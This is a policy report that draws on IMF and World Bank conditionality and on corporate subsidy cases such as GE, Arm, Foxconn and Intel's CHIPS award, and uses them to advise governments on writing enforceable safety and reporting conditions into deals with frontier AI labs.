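The World Bank paid out nearly all its adjustment loans in full, even when borrowers missed their conditions. Dollar and Svensson trace this partly to staff incentives. They quote a former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, who said that boards and parliamentary committees notice unspent money and may cut the next year's budget. By the time evaluators arrive, most of the people responsible have moved to other jobs.

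Voters can rarely correct this in foreign aid. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson 2006) points out that the people who pay for aid and the people who should benefit from it live in different countries. A Kenyan farmer who can see that nothing has changed cannot vote in Sweden or the United States.

Jakob Svensson had already given a more general explanation, along with a remedy. Suppose an aid agency has set aside €50 million for one country on condition that it closes a loss-making grain board, and the government keeps the board open. Paying will at least build some clinics, while refusing will build none and leave the agency to explain the unspent €50 million to its own parliament. So the agency pays. The government could foresee this when it signed, so the condition never gave it a reason to close the board.

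In *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it?*, Svensson (2003) uses a theoretical model to develop a remedy, which is to commit the money to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. For example, the agency might set aside €100 million for two countries, giving €70 million to the one that reforms more and €30 million to the other. The agency spends the whole sum however it divides the money, so it loses nothing by giving less to the country that reforms less.

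Competition also helps the agency judge excuses. If a drought made it impossible to close a grain board, both governments will probably have failed to close theirs. If one closed its board in the same drought, the other's excuse looks weaker.

Comparing countries fairly is difficult. The poorest may lose every year because they have the fewest capable officials, and a donor that cares about poverty will be tempted to pay them regardless. The United States has done something like this since 2004 through its Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that scores poor countries against others at a similar income level and picks its partners largely from those that do well. But large donors also give aid for strategic reasons, and a contest won't stop them from rewarding an ally.

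### Borrowers with powerful friends

The IMF stops payments much more readily than the World Bank did, but it has been more lenient with some countries. In his 2004 article *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Randall Stone examined monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 and found that countries with influence over rich patrons had shorter suspensions. He measured that influence by American aid, membership of post-colonial organisations and voting at the United Nations. The rich patrons are also the IMF's largest shareholders, so a borrower with influence over them could expect its payments to resume sooner.

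Later studies support this. Reinsberg and Stubbs report that countries friendly with powerful donors such as the United States fail to carry out their programmes more often and regain access to loans much faster. Boston University's April 2026 review, *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, also finds favouritism at the drafting stage, with easier conditions for countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders.

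In a country-level deal, the lab's obvious patron is its home government. Before signing, a ministry should decide how it would respond if the American embassy intervened on the lab's behalf.

### Programmes with too many conditions

Some programmes asked for more than any government could have delivered, which added to the problem of weak enforcement. *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) examined 668 IMF programmes approved between 1980 and 2009. Compliance problems interrupted 371 of them, and 241 never resumed. Programmes that started with more conditions were more likely to end this way, even after the researchers accounted for economic shocks, domestic politics and features of the loan.

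Their companion study of 763 programmes from 1980 to 2015 found 512 interruptions. That is 141 more interruptions than in the earlier data, from only 95 more programmes, so the two studies must have counted interruptions differently. The share of programmes that never resumed is similar, at 36% in one study and 38% in the other, so it is the safer figure to quote.

The companion study also found that structural conditions, which require a government to reorganise its institutions or markets, contributed most to interruptions. Reinsberg and colleagues estimate that a programme's chance of interruption rose from 40.4% with no structural conditions to 88.8% with 43, the highest number in the data. Civil service reforms, sales of state companies and the removal of price controls were the most troublesome. Each has opponents who stand to lose at once, while any benefits come later. Interruptions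 lowered investors' confidence and raised the country's borrowing costs, which made another IMF loan more likely.

The more conditions a loan has, the less likely the borrower is to meet them all, partly because of simple arithmetic. If a borrower has a 95% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions are unrelated, it has a 60% chance of meeting all of them when there are ten and a 13% chance when there are forty.

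An older study by the IMF economist Mauro Mecagni came to a different conclusion. He examined 51 interruptions in 36 programmes from 1986 to 1994 and attributed 33 of them to governments failing to keep to agreed policies. He blamed these failures on political events, economic shocks and natural disasters, not on programme design. Reinsberg and colleagues have many more cases and could compare programmes that had few conditions with programmes that had many. But IMF staff may write longer lists of conditions for governments they already distrust, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

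Dollar and Svensson found that the number of conditions made no difference to whether reform took place. This is also consistent with the later studies, which measured whether the programme stopped. A government can reform its trade policy and still have its programme stopped over a minor item on a long list. A longer list did not help on either measure.

The long lists of conditions grew out of the IMF's internal procedure. The department that knows the country drafts the programme, and specialist departments then add conditions on the subjects they care about. Staff would rather accept the additions than take a quarrel to senior management, and the Board seldom looks closely unless the loan is large. One programme for Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian later remarked that "nobody expected Indonesia to fulfill all 117 of these promises".

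Indonesia signed because it needed the money, and borrowers in that position also expect the IMF to waive some of the conditions they fail to meet. Similarly, if the education, interior, health and digital ministries each added a page of conditions to a contract, a lab would sign it, assuming that nobody would ever check most of them.

### Waivers, sensible and otherwise

An IMF waiver can be a sound decision rather than a sign of weakness, even though the borrower missed a condition. The IMF sets its targets months ahead, using forecasts of oil prices, harvests and interest rates that often turn out wrong. A finance ministry that has done everything it promised can still miss a reserves target because the price of fuel has doubled. Stopping its money at that point would deepen the crisis without teaching other borrowers anything useful, and might lead them to avoid the IMF.

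The IMF's rules allow its Board to waive a missed quantitative criterion if the Board is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, for instance because the miss was small or temporary, or because the government is already correcting it.

The Board used this power on 2 December 2026, as IANS's *IMF board unlocks $340 million for Sri Lanka after seventh review* (2026) reports. Sri Lanka had missed its end-of-June target for international reserves and broken two standing conditions, one on overdue foreign payments and the other on import restrictions. During an oil-price shock and a war in the Middle East, the Board waived all three, called the country's performance "broadly satisfactory" and released the $340 million. Three waivers is a lot for one review, but the IMF announced each of them that day, so Sri Lankan newspapers could ask what had gone wrong and whether it would happen again.

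The paperwork can help an outsider tell a reasoned waiver from a lender quietly giving up. In a reasoned waiver, someone with authority names the missed condition before the lender releases the money, gives a cause, and sets a new date or a corrective step. The cause should also hold up when the borrower is compared with others that faced the same shock. When a lender is giving up, the condition tends to disappear from the next review or return as a softer commitment that needs no waiver. A borrower that needs the same waiver for a third time will probably never meet the condition.

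The best evidence is what the borrower does after a waiver, and the IMF's record on this is mixed. In 2002, IMF staff conceded that colleagues had read the guidance on waivers and prior actions so loosely that it had lost much of its force. A 2005 IMF review found that waivers for structural conditions had not become rarer, and had become more common in one class of loans. But governments were carrying out more of the reforms for which they had received a waiver. This suggests that many of the waivers extended a deadline rather than removing the requirement, as a good waiver should.

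The IMF later took the more drastic step of abolishing structural performance criteria, which were reforms that held up a loan instalment if a government missed them and got no waiver. *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes the change. The IMF can still demand a reform as a prior action, but its other structural conditions are now benchmarks, which need no waiver if missed. This ended many waivers that were granted as a formality, but it also replaced a separate decision on each missed reform with a general judgement about the whole programme. The IMF's public database of programme conditions, MONA, partly makes up for this because outsiders can use it to follow individual commitments.

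The IMF's latest review covers 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024, according to the presentation for the *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). The IMF's Board concluded the review on 14 September 2026. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that the programmes responded quickly to the pandemic and later shocks, but that repeated shocks and implementation failures kept some countries from recovering. The IMF now wants programmes to avoid excessive conditions and to consider what each government can carry out. It will also assess programmes more systematically when they end.

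The IMF had already tried to shorten its lists of conditions with a "Streamlining Initiative" in 2002, which Reinsberg and colleagues judge not particularly effective. It's too early to say whether the new attempt will do better. A government that wants a short list of conditions for a lab should probably set a maximum number before its ministries suggest any.

### How far the comparison with labs holds

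A lender pays in tranches, so it can withhold money until it has paid the last one. Much of what a state gives a lab cannot be divided this way. A state gives a planning permit or a minister's endorsement all at once and can seldom take it back. Chile's memorandum with OpenAI includes no payments in its first stage. A state that pays for software every month has more leverage because it can make some of those payments conditional on safety checks.

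The lender can also wait more easily than the borrower. When the IMF withholds a tranche, the borrower runs short of dollars while the IMF's own offices operate as usual. A state whose staff rely on a lab's product, as Singapore's government programmers do, would feel a suspension before the lab did. Lenders gave way despite their easier position, so a state that already depends on a product should expect enforcement to be harder still.

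This makes prior actions more valuable in a deal with a lab than in a loan, because the state can insist on them before it depends on the lab. The World Bank has moved toward prior actions. In 2004 it replaced adjustment loans with development policy financing, and it now pays out most of these loans all at once, after the borrower has completed the agreed steps. The weakness of prior actions is that they can only cover what a lab can do in advance. A lab can set up a reporting channel before the contract starts, but nobody can know then whether it will use the channel two years later.

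In some ways, a state is better placed than the IMF to enforce its conditions. A government can fine a company that operates on its territory or pass a law that binds it, whereas the IMF can do neither to a borrower. The citizens who would suffer from a bad AI deal can also vote against ministers who ignore a breach, if they hear about it.

A state can also adapt Svensson's contest if it buys from more than one lab. A ministry with €20 million a year for AI tools could guarantee €7 million to each of two suppliers and award the other €6 million to the one that had reported incidents more promptly and fully. If both reported late, the ministry might suspect that its own reporting form was the problem. There would be less competition than among a dozen borrowing countries, because there are only a few frontier labs and staff who have learned one company's tools will resist a change. The ministry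 would also have to check the reports carefully, or the prize would tempt a lab to leave out its worst incidents.

Dollar and Svensson's main finding is harder to apply to labs, because a company has no elections or ethnic divisions and its board can change policy quickly. Still, people inside a lab disagree about safety much as cabinet members disagree about subsidies. A head of safety who wants three more weeks of testing before a release will have a stronger case if a government contract requires them. Before drafting anything, an official could ask the lab's safety staff which of their own commitments would be hardest to keep if a rival were about to release a better model.

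## When governments enforced conditions on company subsidies

A state that enforces a subsidy condition against a company may lose jobs and investment, because the company, unlike a country borrowing from the IMF, can build its next factory somewhere else. Frontier labs can also leave. Some governments have still made companies pay for broken promises, while others have released companies from contracts that looked much stricter.

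### General Electric pays €50 million

In 2014 the American company General Electric (GE) needed the French government's approval to buy the energy business of Alstom, a French engineering group. President François Hollande and his economy minister had criticised the $17 billion bid. *GE sweetens Alstom bid with new pledge on French jobs* (Lorenzetti, 2014) reports that GE's chief executive offered to create 1,000 industrial jobs in France after meeting Hollande in May. GE finally committed to creating 1,000 net new jobs by the end of 2018, with a penalty of €50,000 for each job short of that target.

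Demand for gas turbines then weakened. IndustryWeek's *GE Didn't Deliver on Jobs. Now, France Wants Up to $60 Million* (2019) reports that the finance ministry counted 323 new jobs by the end of April 2018, a figure that unions and local officials disputed. In June, GE's chief executive told the finance minister that the company could not meet the target. His successor, Larry Culp, took over in October and promised within weeks to pay the full €50 million if GE did not create the jobs, according to BusinessWorld's *GE to pay penalty if it falls short of French job pledges*.

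The finance ministry announced the payment in February 2019. Thomas (2019) reported for Reuters that GE had created a net 25 jobs. The count was net, so GE could not count new posts at one plant while cutting them at another. The ministry acknowledged the weak demand for turbines but still collected the money.

The €50 million went into a fund to bring industry back to the areas where GE had plants. GE sat on the fund's board alongside local authorities and the government, which may have made paying easier to accept. France still didn't get its jobs. The penalty was about a third of 1% of the original bid, so GE may have regarded it as a tolerable price for winning approval.

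### Kraft, Pfizer and the promise to double Arm

In September 2009, the American food company Kraft announced its interest in buying the British chocolate maker Cadbury. Cadbury had already decided to close its Somerdale factory, near Bristol, and move production to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open, which won it some goodwill during the contested takeover. LSE's *Contributing to post-Cadbury rule changes for UK corporate takeovers* values the deal at about £11.5 billion. In February 2010, a week after Cadbury's shareholders approved the deal, Kraft announced that it would close the factory, cutting around 400 jobs, as Just Food reported.

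The Takeover Panel, which polices British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft in May but could not fine the company, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010). Kraft's general counsel said the company had "never made a promise or a commitment" to keep the Somerdale factory open, only a statement of belief, and the statement's wording gave his claim some support. A banker who had advised Kraft withdrew as a candidate to run the Panel. A parliamentary committee asked for close monitoring of Kraft's other undertakings, but the factory remained closed.

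The Panel tightened its rules in 2011, but a second dispute exposed a gap in them. According to Fortune (2016), the American drugmaker Pfizer described a vague long-term commitment to Britain as legally binding when it was bidding for AstraZeneca in 2014. Its chief executive then admitted to members of parliament that he planned job cuts. Pfizer eventually dropped its bid.

Since 12 January 2015, the takeover rules have distinguished between two kinds of statement, as Osborne Clarke's *After the affair* explains. A bidder can state an intention, which must be honest and reasonable when stated, or give a "post-offer undertaking", which is binding. A company that gives an undertaking must send the Panel written reports on its compliance, and the Panel can appoint an independent supervisor.

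SoftBank, the Japanese investor that later joined OpenAI's Stargate project, was the first bidder to give such undertakings. When it bought the chip designer Arm for £24 billion in 2016, it agreed to at least double Arm's British staff within five years and keep the headquarters in Cambridge. Conventus Law (2016) notes that SoftBank attached no qualifications to its undertakings and that the accountancy firm Grant Thornton became their independent supervisor. SoftBank also agreed to keep the share of technical staff in line with past trends, so it could not meet the staffing target by hiring only non-technical workers.

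City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs* reports that the companies published their staff numbers at the time of the takeover, so the starting point was public. ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* reports that British staff rose from 1,749 to 2,173 in the first year. That increase of 424 exceeded the average of 350 a year that SoftBank needed. SoftBank could still have fallen behind in the remaining four years, and nobody had yet needed to penalise it, so Arm is better evidence about monitoring than about penalties.

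British rules don't require a bidder to give undertakings. Herbert Smith Freehills' *UK Takeover Code* (2016) says most bidders choose the softer statement of intention, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2017), the law firm that advised the Panel on the Arm undertakings, expected undertakings to remain rare. An official negotiating with a lab can still use the distinction by asking the lab which of its statements it is willing to be held to. When OpenAI announced Stargate UK, it said only that it would consider taking computing capacity, which is closer to Kraft's statement than to SoftBank's undertakings.

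### South Korea's export targets

In the 1960s, South Korea's government gave companies cheap credit and tax breaks on the condition that they met explicit export targets. The economist Alice Amsden, in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), argued that many poor countries subsidised industry at the time but that Korea was unusually strict about getting something in return. Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, treat this as one of the successful early examples of conditions on business support.

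Exports were a suitable target because they pass through customs, and a foreign customer has no reason to buy bad goods to help a Korean company reach its quota. The state also controlled the banks, so it could punish a company that missed its target by denying it the next loan, without going to court or recovering money already spent.

The evidence is less clear for the 1970s, when the government promoted six heavy industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics. Mazzucato and Rodrik write that officials watched companies closely, but that the exact targets are unclear and the government rescued companies in financial trouble. Reid, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, presents the same decade as a success for strict conditions. The industries did grow, but that alone does not prove that the conditions were the cause.

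President Park Chung Hee also ran an authoritarian government, and a company that lost its credit had few places to appeal. A democracy negotiating with a foreign lab could copy the clear targets and repeated loans, but not the political setting.

### Foxconn's smaller contract

In 2017 Wisconsin offered Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, up to $2.85 billion in tax credits. In return Foxconn was to create 13,000 jobs and invest $10 billion, according to FOX6's *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*. Foxconn soon scaled back its plans. PBS Wisconsin reports that the state's economic development agency refused to pay any credits under the original contract because Foxconn had not hired enough people. Refusing was easy because the credits were due only after the hiring.

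In April 2021, Wisconsin and Foxconn signed a new contract. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*, Foxconn could receive up to $80 million in credits for creating 1,454 jobs at an average wage of $53,875 and investing $672 million by 2026.

| | Original contract | 2021 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tax credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million |
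| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 |
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million |
| Maximum credits per job | about $219,000 | about $55,000 |

Wisconsin cut Foxconn's jobs target by 89%, but it cut the credits by even more, 97%. Foxconn also had to reach at least 80% of an agreed number of jobs each year to qualify for that year's credits, which meant 481 employees for 2020.

A state law required auditors to examine the agency's handling of the credits every year for five years. The auditors wrote to the audit committee that they had recommended the agency change its written procedures (Wisconsin Legislature). The new contract had support from both Democrats and Republicans. Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, had inherited the original contract from a Republican. A Republican senator on the agency's board voted for the change, citing market conditions (Feyen 2021, *Feyen Votes to Solidify Foxconn's Future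 in Wisconsin*).

Local governments in Wisconsin had already spent heavily on land, roads and water for the much larger factory, and withholding tax credits did not recover that money.

### Intel and the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to bring chip factories to the United States. The law, codified as *Semiconductor incentives* in the U.S. Code, requires the Commerce Department to set start and completion dates for every project and to recover money progressively if the company misses them. The department may waive recovery only if it formally finds that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and it must notify Congress.

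The department added its own terms in 2023. Applicants for more than $150 million had to submit a childcare plan, according to NIST, the agency that runs the programme. KSL's *Feds hardwire child care benefits to $39B in CHIPS Act funding* reports that they also had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government.

The Commerce Department used profit-sharing mainly to get honest forecasts from companies, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A company that expects to earn $10 billion from a factory might forecast only $6 billion to make it seem to need a larger grant. If the company must hand over part of any profit above an agreed level, the low forecast could cost it money later. By July 2025 the department had negotiated such terms for 27 of 40 projects.

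Under the agreement Intel signed in November 2024, it could receive up to $7.865 billion for six projects, with most payments tied to construction and production milestones. By the following August it had received about $2.2 billion. Intel (2025) told investors that the Trump administration had agreed on 22 August 2025 to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company's shares, some of them held in escrow until the later payments. The money would come from the remaining $5.7 billion of the award and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure chips.

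In return for the shares, the government also released Intel from most of the conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists the removal of the milestones, the profit-sharing and any workforce requirements beyond those in law. Intel still cannot use the money for dividends or share buybacks. It also still faces limits on expanding in certain countries, including China, and on joint research with certain foreign organisations.

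The amendment kept a clause on Intel's commitments to workers, but that clause applies only until the projects are complete. It also redefined "complete" to mean that Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which Intel certified it had already done. The Commerce Department then treated all six projects as complete. It is hard to see how Intel could breach the clause after August 2025. The right to recover money for late completion also remains, but the projects already count as complete. According to GAO, Intel no longer has to report progress on the deleted milestones.

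The deal gave the public a stake worth $8.9 billion at the time and about $44.6 billion by 15 July 2026. But owning the shares does not oblige Intel to finish a factory in Ohio, which was one purpose of the original award. It also gives the government a financial reason not to penalize Intel heavily, since doing so would reduce the value of its own shares. Any finance ministry that took equity in a lab would face the same conflict.

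Intel's treatment was exceptional within the programme, and payment in stages was still working for most companies. The department amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026, and some of the changes removed childcare requirements. It dropped profit-sharing for two projects and revised it for a third. But GAO also found that 11 companies had received payments for 24 completed milestones and had met every contractual deadline that applied.

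### How often states use clawbacks

American states write many rules about recovering subsidies. In 2012 the research group Good Jobs First, a critic of poorly controlled subsidies, examined 238 state programmes that together cost more than $11 billion a year. Its report, *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, found that 90% of the programmes required companies to report on their results. Agencies did not verify the reports in 31% of those, so about 62% of all programmes both required reports and verified them. About three-quarters had some penalty for failure.

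Those figures are old and describe rules on paper. *Local Governments as Risk Takers and Risk Reducers*, a survey of more than 1,600 American local governments, has a similar limitation. It found that most used both subsidies and controls such as clawbacks, and that those that gave more subsidies tended to have more controls.

It is much harder to learn how often governments recover money. Tennessee gave almost $758 million to about 570 companies over eight years and tried to recover money dozens of times, according to The Center Square. When the news service asked for the amount recovered, the state did not provide a figure.

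Even a full list of recovered subsidies would leave out many failures, because officials can change a target before the company misses it. Nathan Jensen and Calvin Thrall requested contracts from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives companies cash for creating jobs, and recorded which companies tried to block disclosure. They reported in ProMarket (2021) that the companies most likely to object were those with unpublished amendments that lowered job targets, changed the calculations or extended deadlines. Companies that had openly admitted missing their targets were less likely to object. In one case, the parties amended a contract the day before the company's job figures were due.

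New York did something similar. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a 2016 state audit which found that staff regularly adjusted job targets afterwards to match what companies had achieved, so those companies had complied on paper. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that companies met their original targets, unless the government publishes every amendment with the old and new wording side by side.

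### Comparing the six cases

Mazzucato and Rodrik offer a way to sort such conditions. They first exclude anything the subsidy already pays for. If a government subsidises a lab to build a data centre, the data centre is what the government bought. A requirement to let government experts test the lab's models would be a condition, because without the subsidy the lab would regard it as a burden.

Their taxonomy then asks four questions about each condition:

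1. What should the company do? It might offer fair access to its product, direct its work toward a public goal, share profits, or reinvest them.
2. Are the terms fixed for everyone, or does each company negotiate its own?
3. How do the state and the company divide losses if the project fails and gains if it succeeds?
4. Is there a measurable test, and who applies it?

In the ScotWind program, companies bidding to build wind farms off Scotland wrote their own commitments on local spending. A company that spends less than 25% of what it finally committed will not get its lease. A lab could likewise propose its own safety commitments, provided that the state sets a minimum and withholds something valuable until the lab meets it.

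Criscuolo and colleagues found that British regional grants raised manufacturing employment in smaller firms, but larger firms took the money without changing much. A frontier lab would presumably behave more like the larger firms, since a modest grant matters little to it.

For the six cases here, the taxonomy's questions about measurement are useful but leave out legal force and politics.

| Case | Measurable target | Legal force | Who checked | When the company benefited | Political cost of enforcing |
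|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | Net new jobs | Contract with a fixed penalty | Finance ministry; unions disputed its count | Before performance | Low, since voters had lost promised jobs |
| SoftBank | Staff numbers and location | Binding undertaking | Independent supervisor | Before performance | Low, since the Panel was responsible |
| South Korea, 1960s | Exports | State control of credit | Government | Repeatedly, with each loan | Low under authoritarian rule |
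| Kraft | One factory stays open | None | Nobody until it closed | Before performance | Low, but the Panel had few powers |
| Foxconn | Jobs and investment | Contract | State agency and auditors | After performance | Moderate, since the state still wanted the plant |
| Intel | Construction and production milestones | Contract and statute | Commerce Department | Mostly after performance, until the amendment | High, since the government wanted a strong Intel |

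Kraft's pledge was the easiest of the six to check, because a factory is either open or closed, but it had no legal force. Intel's obligations were legally binding and had set dates, with an agency to check compliance, but the government still gave up most of them. So neither a clear target nor a binding contract is enough by itself.

Timing helped Wisconsin and South Korea because each could still withhold something the company wanted. France had already approved GE's purchase, so it had to collect money afterwards. The agreed sum per missing job made this easier because officials did not have to prove how much harm the shortfall had caused.

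In France, Wisconsin and Washington, a later government decided what to do about its predecessor's deal. President Emmanuel Macron's government collected from GE, although Macron had been economy minister under Hollande. Evers had not signed the Foxconn contract, so he could refuse to pay without admitting a mistake. But the Trump administration had not written the CHIPS Act's terms either, and it dropped the ones it disliked, including the childcare rules, which had mostly Democratic support. The limits on chip-making in China survived because both parties wanted them. A safety condition should last longer if the opposition would also defend it, so it may be worth showing opposition leaders the draft before the minister signs.

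Six cases cannot support a precise rule. They are all famous, and analysts chose them partly because their outcomes were interesting. Several favourable features also tend to occur together, so it is unclear from these cases how much an independent supervisor, for example, would have helped in France. The cases are more useful for disproving simple claims. The Intel case is enough to show that a state does not always enforce a condition when the contract allows it to.

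The conditions also concerned things that companies already count, such as the number of people on GE's payroll. A lab may have no comparable figure for how often its models behave dangerously, and the government may have no independent way to find out.

### The case for flexible terms

Companies often miss targets without acting in bad faith. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, companies blamed delays in CHIPS projects on uncertainty about federal funding and shortages of skilled workers, and weak customer demand also seems to have contributed. If Wisconsin had insisted on all 13,000 jobs, it might have lost the 1,454 that Foxconn was still offering.

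In *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, Schmitz argues more broadly for flexibility. Korean planners knew which technologies they wanted because richer countries already used them. Governments that support new technologies do not know what success will look like, so fixed targets may commit a company to the wrong thing. Schmitz would use repayable advances, milestones that the parties can revise, and evaluation afterward. He would set firm targets at the start only for matters that are stable and easy to measure.

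His main evidence comes from the EU's Important Projects of Common European Interest, which let governments subsidise strategic industries under strict conditions. Approval routinely takes four to five years, and 14 of the 27 member states have never taken part. Companies must often show that a project goes beyond the best technology in the world. For the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, that would have meant building something more advanced in Europe than its factories at home, which it has strategic reasons to avoid. Some companies also keep their projects just below €50 million, the level at which clawback rules apply.

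Many of these problems come from slow approvals and badly chosen tests. They do not justify letting a company out of a simple promise. A promise to report a serious failure to the government, for instance, makes just as much sense after the market changes.

Severe clawbacks can also be unfair. Kutak Rock, a law firm that takes the business side, objects to contracts that recover the whole subsidy when a company stops performing near the end of a long agreement. If a company keeps 100 jobs for nine years of a ten-year contract, taking back every dollar ignores the nine years of jobs the public received. A proportionate clawback would recover about a tenth of the subsidy. Officials are more likely to use it because it won't bankrupt a local employer.

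The ordinary CHIPS contracts are a good model. They set three dates for each project. A company that misses the "anticipated" date for a milestone still gets the payment tied to it, but loses that payment if it misses the later "due" date. If it has not finished the whole project by the "clawback" date, the government may demand back money it has already paid. One company moved all three dates and delayed two projects by two years, but added a third project that it could open sooner. The public may well be better off as a result, and auditors could see what had changed.

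The same approach could work in a deal with a lab. Suppose a lab must build a secure system for sharing information with a ministry. The contract might set March as the expected completion date, stop a payment if the system isn't finished by June, and let the government recover earlier payments if it isn't finished by December. The lab could switch to a better technical design without asking to be released from the obligation.

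The contract should also set rules for amending it. Wisconsin's experience suggests that the state should reduce the benefit whenever it reduces the company's obligation, and the Texas contracts suggest publishing the change before the original deadline passes. Under those rules, a minister could still rescue a useful project, but would have to explain to voters what the country was giving up.

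## Choosing a legal form that binds

Deadlines, clawbacks and amendment rules help a state only if they are in a document that someone can enforce. Governments can choose from six main legal forms when dealing with a frontier lab. This comparison is a rough guide because national laws differ.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Time to agree | What it can cover | After a change of government | Can the public read it? |
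|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Usually nobody | Weeks or months | Anything, including plans that are still vague | A new minister can ignore it | Only if the parties publish it |
| Public commitment | Usually nobody, unless it misleads consumers | Days or weeks | Anything the lab controls, in any country | It stands, but officials may stop asking about it | Yes, but often without proof that the lab kept it |
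| Procurement contract | The buyer, by withholding payment, terminating or suing | Months, or less with standard terms | The product, its use and reports about it | It binds until it expires or the parties change it | Often only in part |
| Grant or site agreement | The funding body or landowner | Months or years | The project, plus conditions on the company | It binds, but a new government can agree to weaken it | Often only in part |
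| Operating licence | A regulator, by refusing or revoking it | Years if parliament must first pass a law | Whatever the law lets the regulator consider | It survives, though new leaders may apply it differently | Usually the rules, seldom the application |
| Statute | Regulators, courts and sometimes citizens | Usually years | Every company in its scope | It survives until parliament changes it | Yes |

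An operating licence is permission a company must hold before doing something, as a bank must before taking deposits. Public commitments are weaker, but breaking one can still have legal consequences. British takeover rules made SoftBank's undertakings on Arm binding, and California's attorney general is suing OpenAI partly for allegedly misleading the public about its testing.

The legal forms also differ in which models they can cover. A ministry that buys ChatGPT licences can ask for test results on the model it is buying, but it has little claim over a model that OpenAI is still training in California. A lease on a data-centre site may last twenty years. The lab will replace its models many times in that period, so any safety conditions in the lease should apply to whichever models the lab runs there.

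### Britain's memorandum after seven months

The British government's memorandum with OpenAI committed the two sides to very little beyond collaboration. In March 2026 the technology department admitted that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*. The department was answering a freedom-of-information request from Valliance, an AI consultancy, and its reply covered the memorandum's first seven months. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Valliance had asked which problems the government had prioritised, when the public might see value and how many projects had moved beyond the experimental stage.

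The government was responsible for most of this inaction. The department had to choose a public service, find a team willing to run a trial and get permission to use the data. The memorandum did not require either side to hold a trial, and the department's reply isn't evidence that OpenAI refused to take part or broke a promise. The reply covered only trials, so the two sides may have cooperated in other ways, such as sharing security information.

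Valliance sells AI projects and wants governments to start more of them. Some citizens will also be relieved that the department did not rush. But the memorandum named no official and set no date, so nobody in either organisation had a deadline to meet. If it had required the department to choose a project within three months, ministers would have noticed the delay long before the consultancy did.

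### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on labs' own promises comes from the United States. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

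Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. They searched for documents in which the company showed what it had done, counting only those it had published itself by the end of 2024 and ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored one on a question if its documents were good enough evidence and zero if they were not.

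The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

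A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a lab has good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some signatories also developed few models of their own and had little to protect. OpenAI scored high, but it might have done the same work without promising anything to the White House. The scores are also two years old, so they record how the first promises fared but are no guide to how the labs behave now.

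The drafting caused some of the trouble. Companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which a lab could claim to have done by hiring fifty people or by changing one person's job title. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company whose newest model was slightly weaker than GPT-4 could argue that the commitments didn't apply to it. In September the White House changed the text for the next group of signatories to cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

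The White House had not arranged for anyone to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments state what would count as proof, set different commitments for companies with different roles, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. A negotiator can also use all three in a contract.

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments that companies had made to Biden's administration. The companies had intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. Such commitments can remain in place for years without anyone asking whether the companies keep them.

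### An accord with some deadlines

President Trump obtained a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for each company:

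1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The accord created no legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

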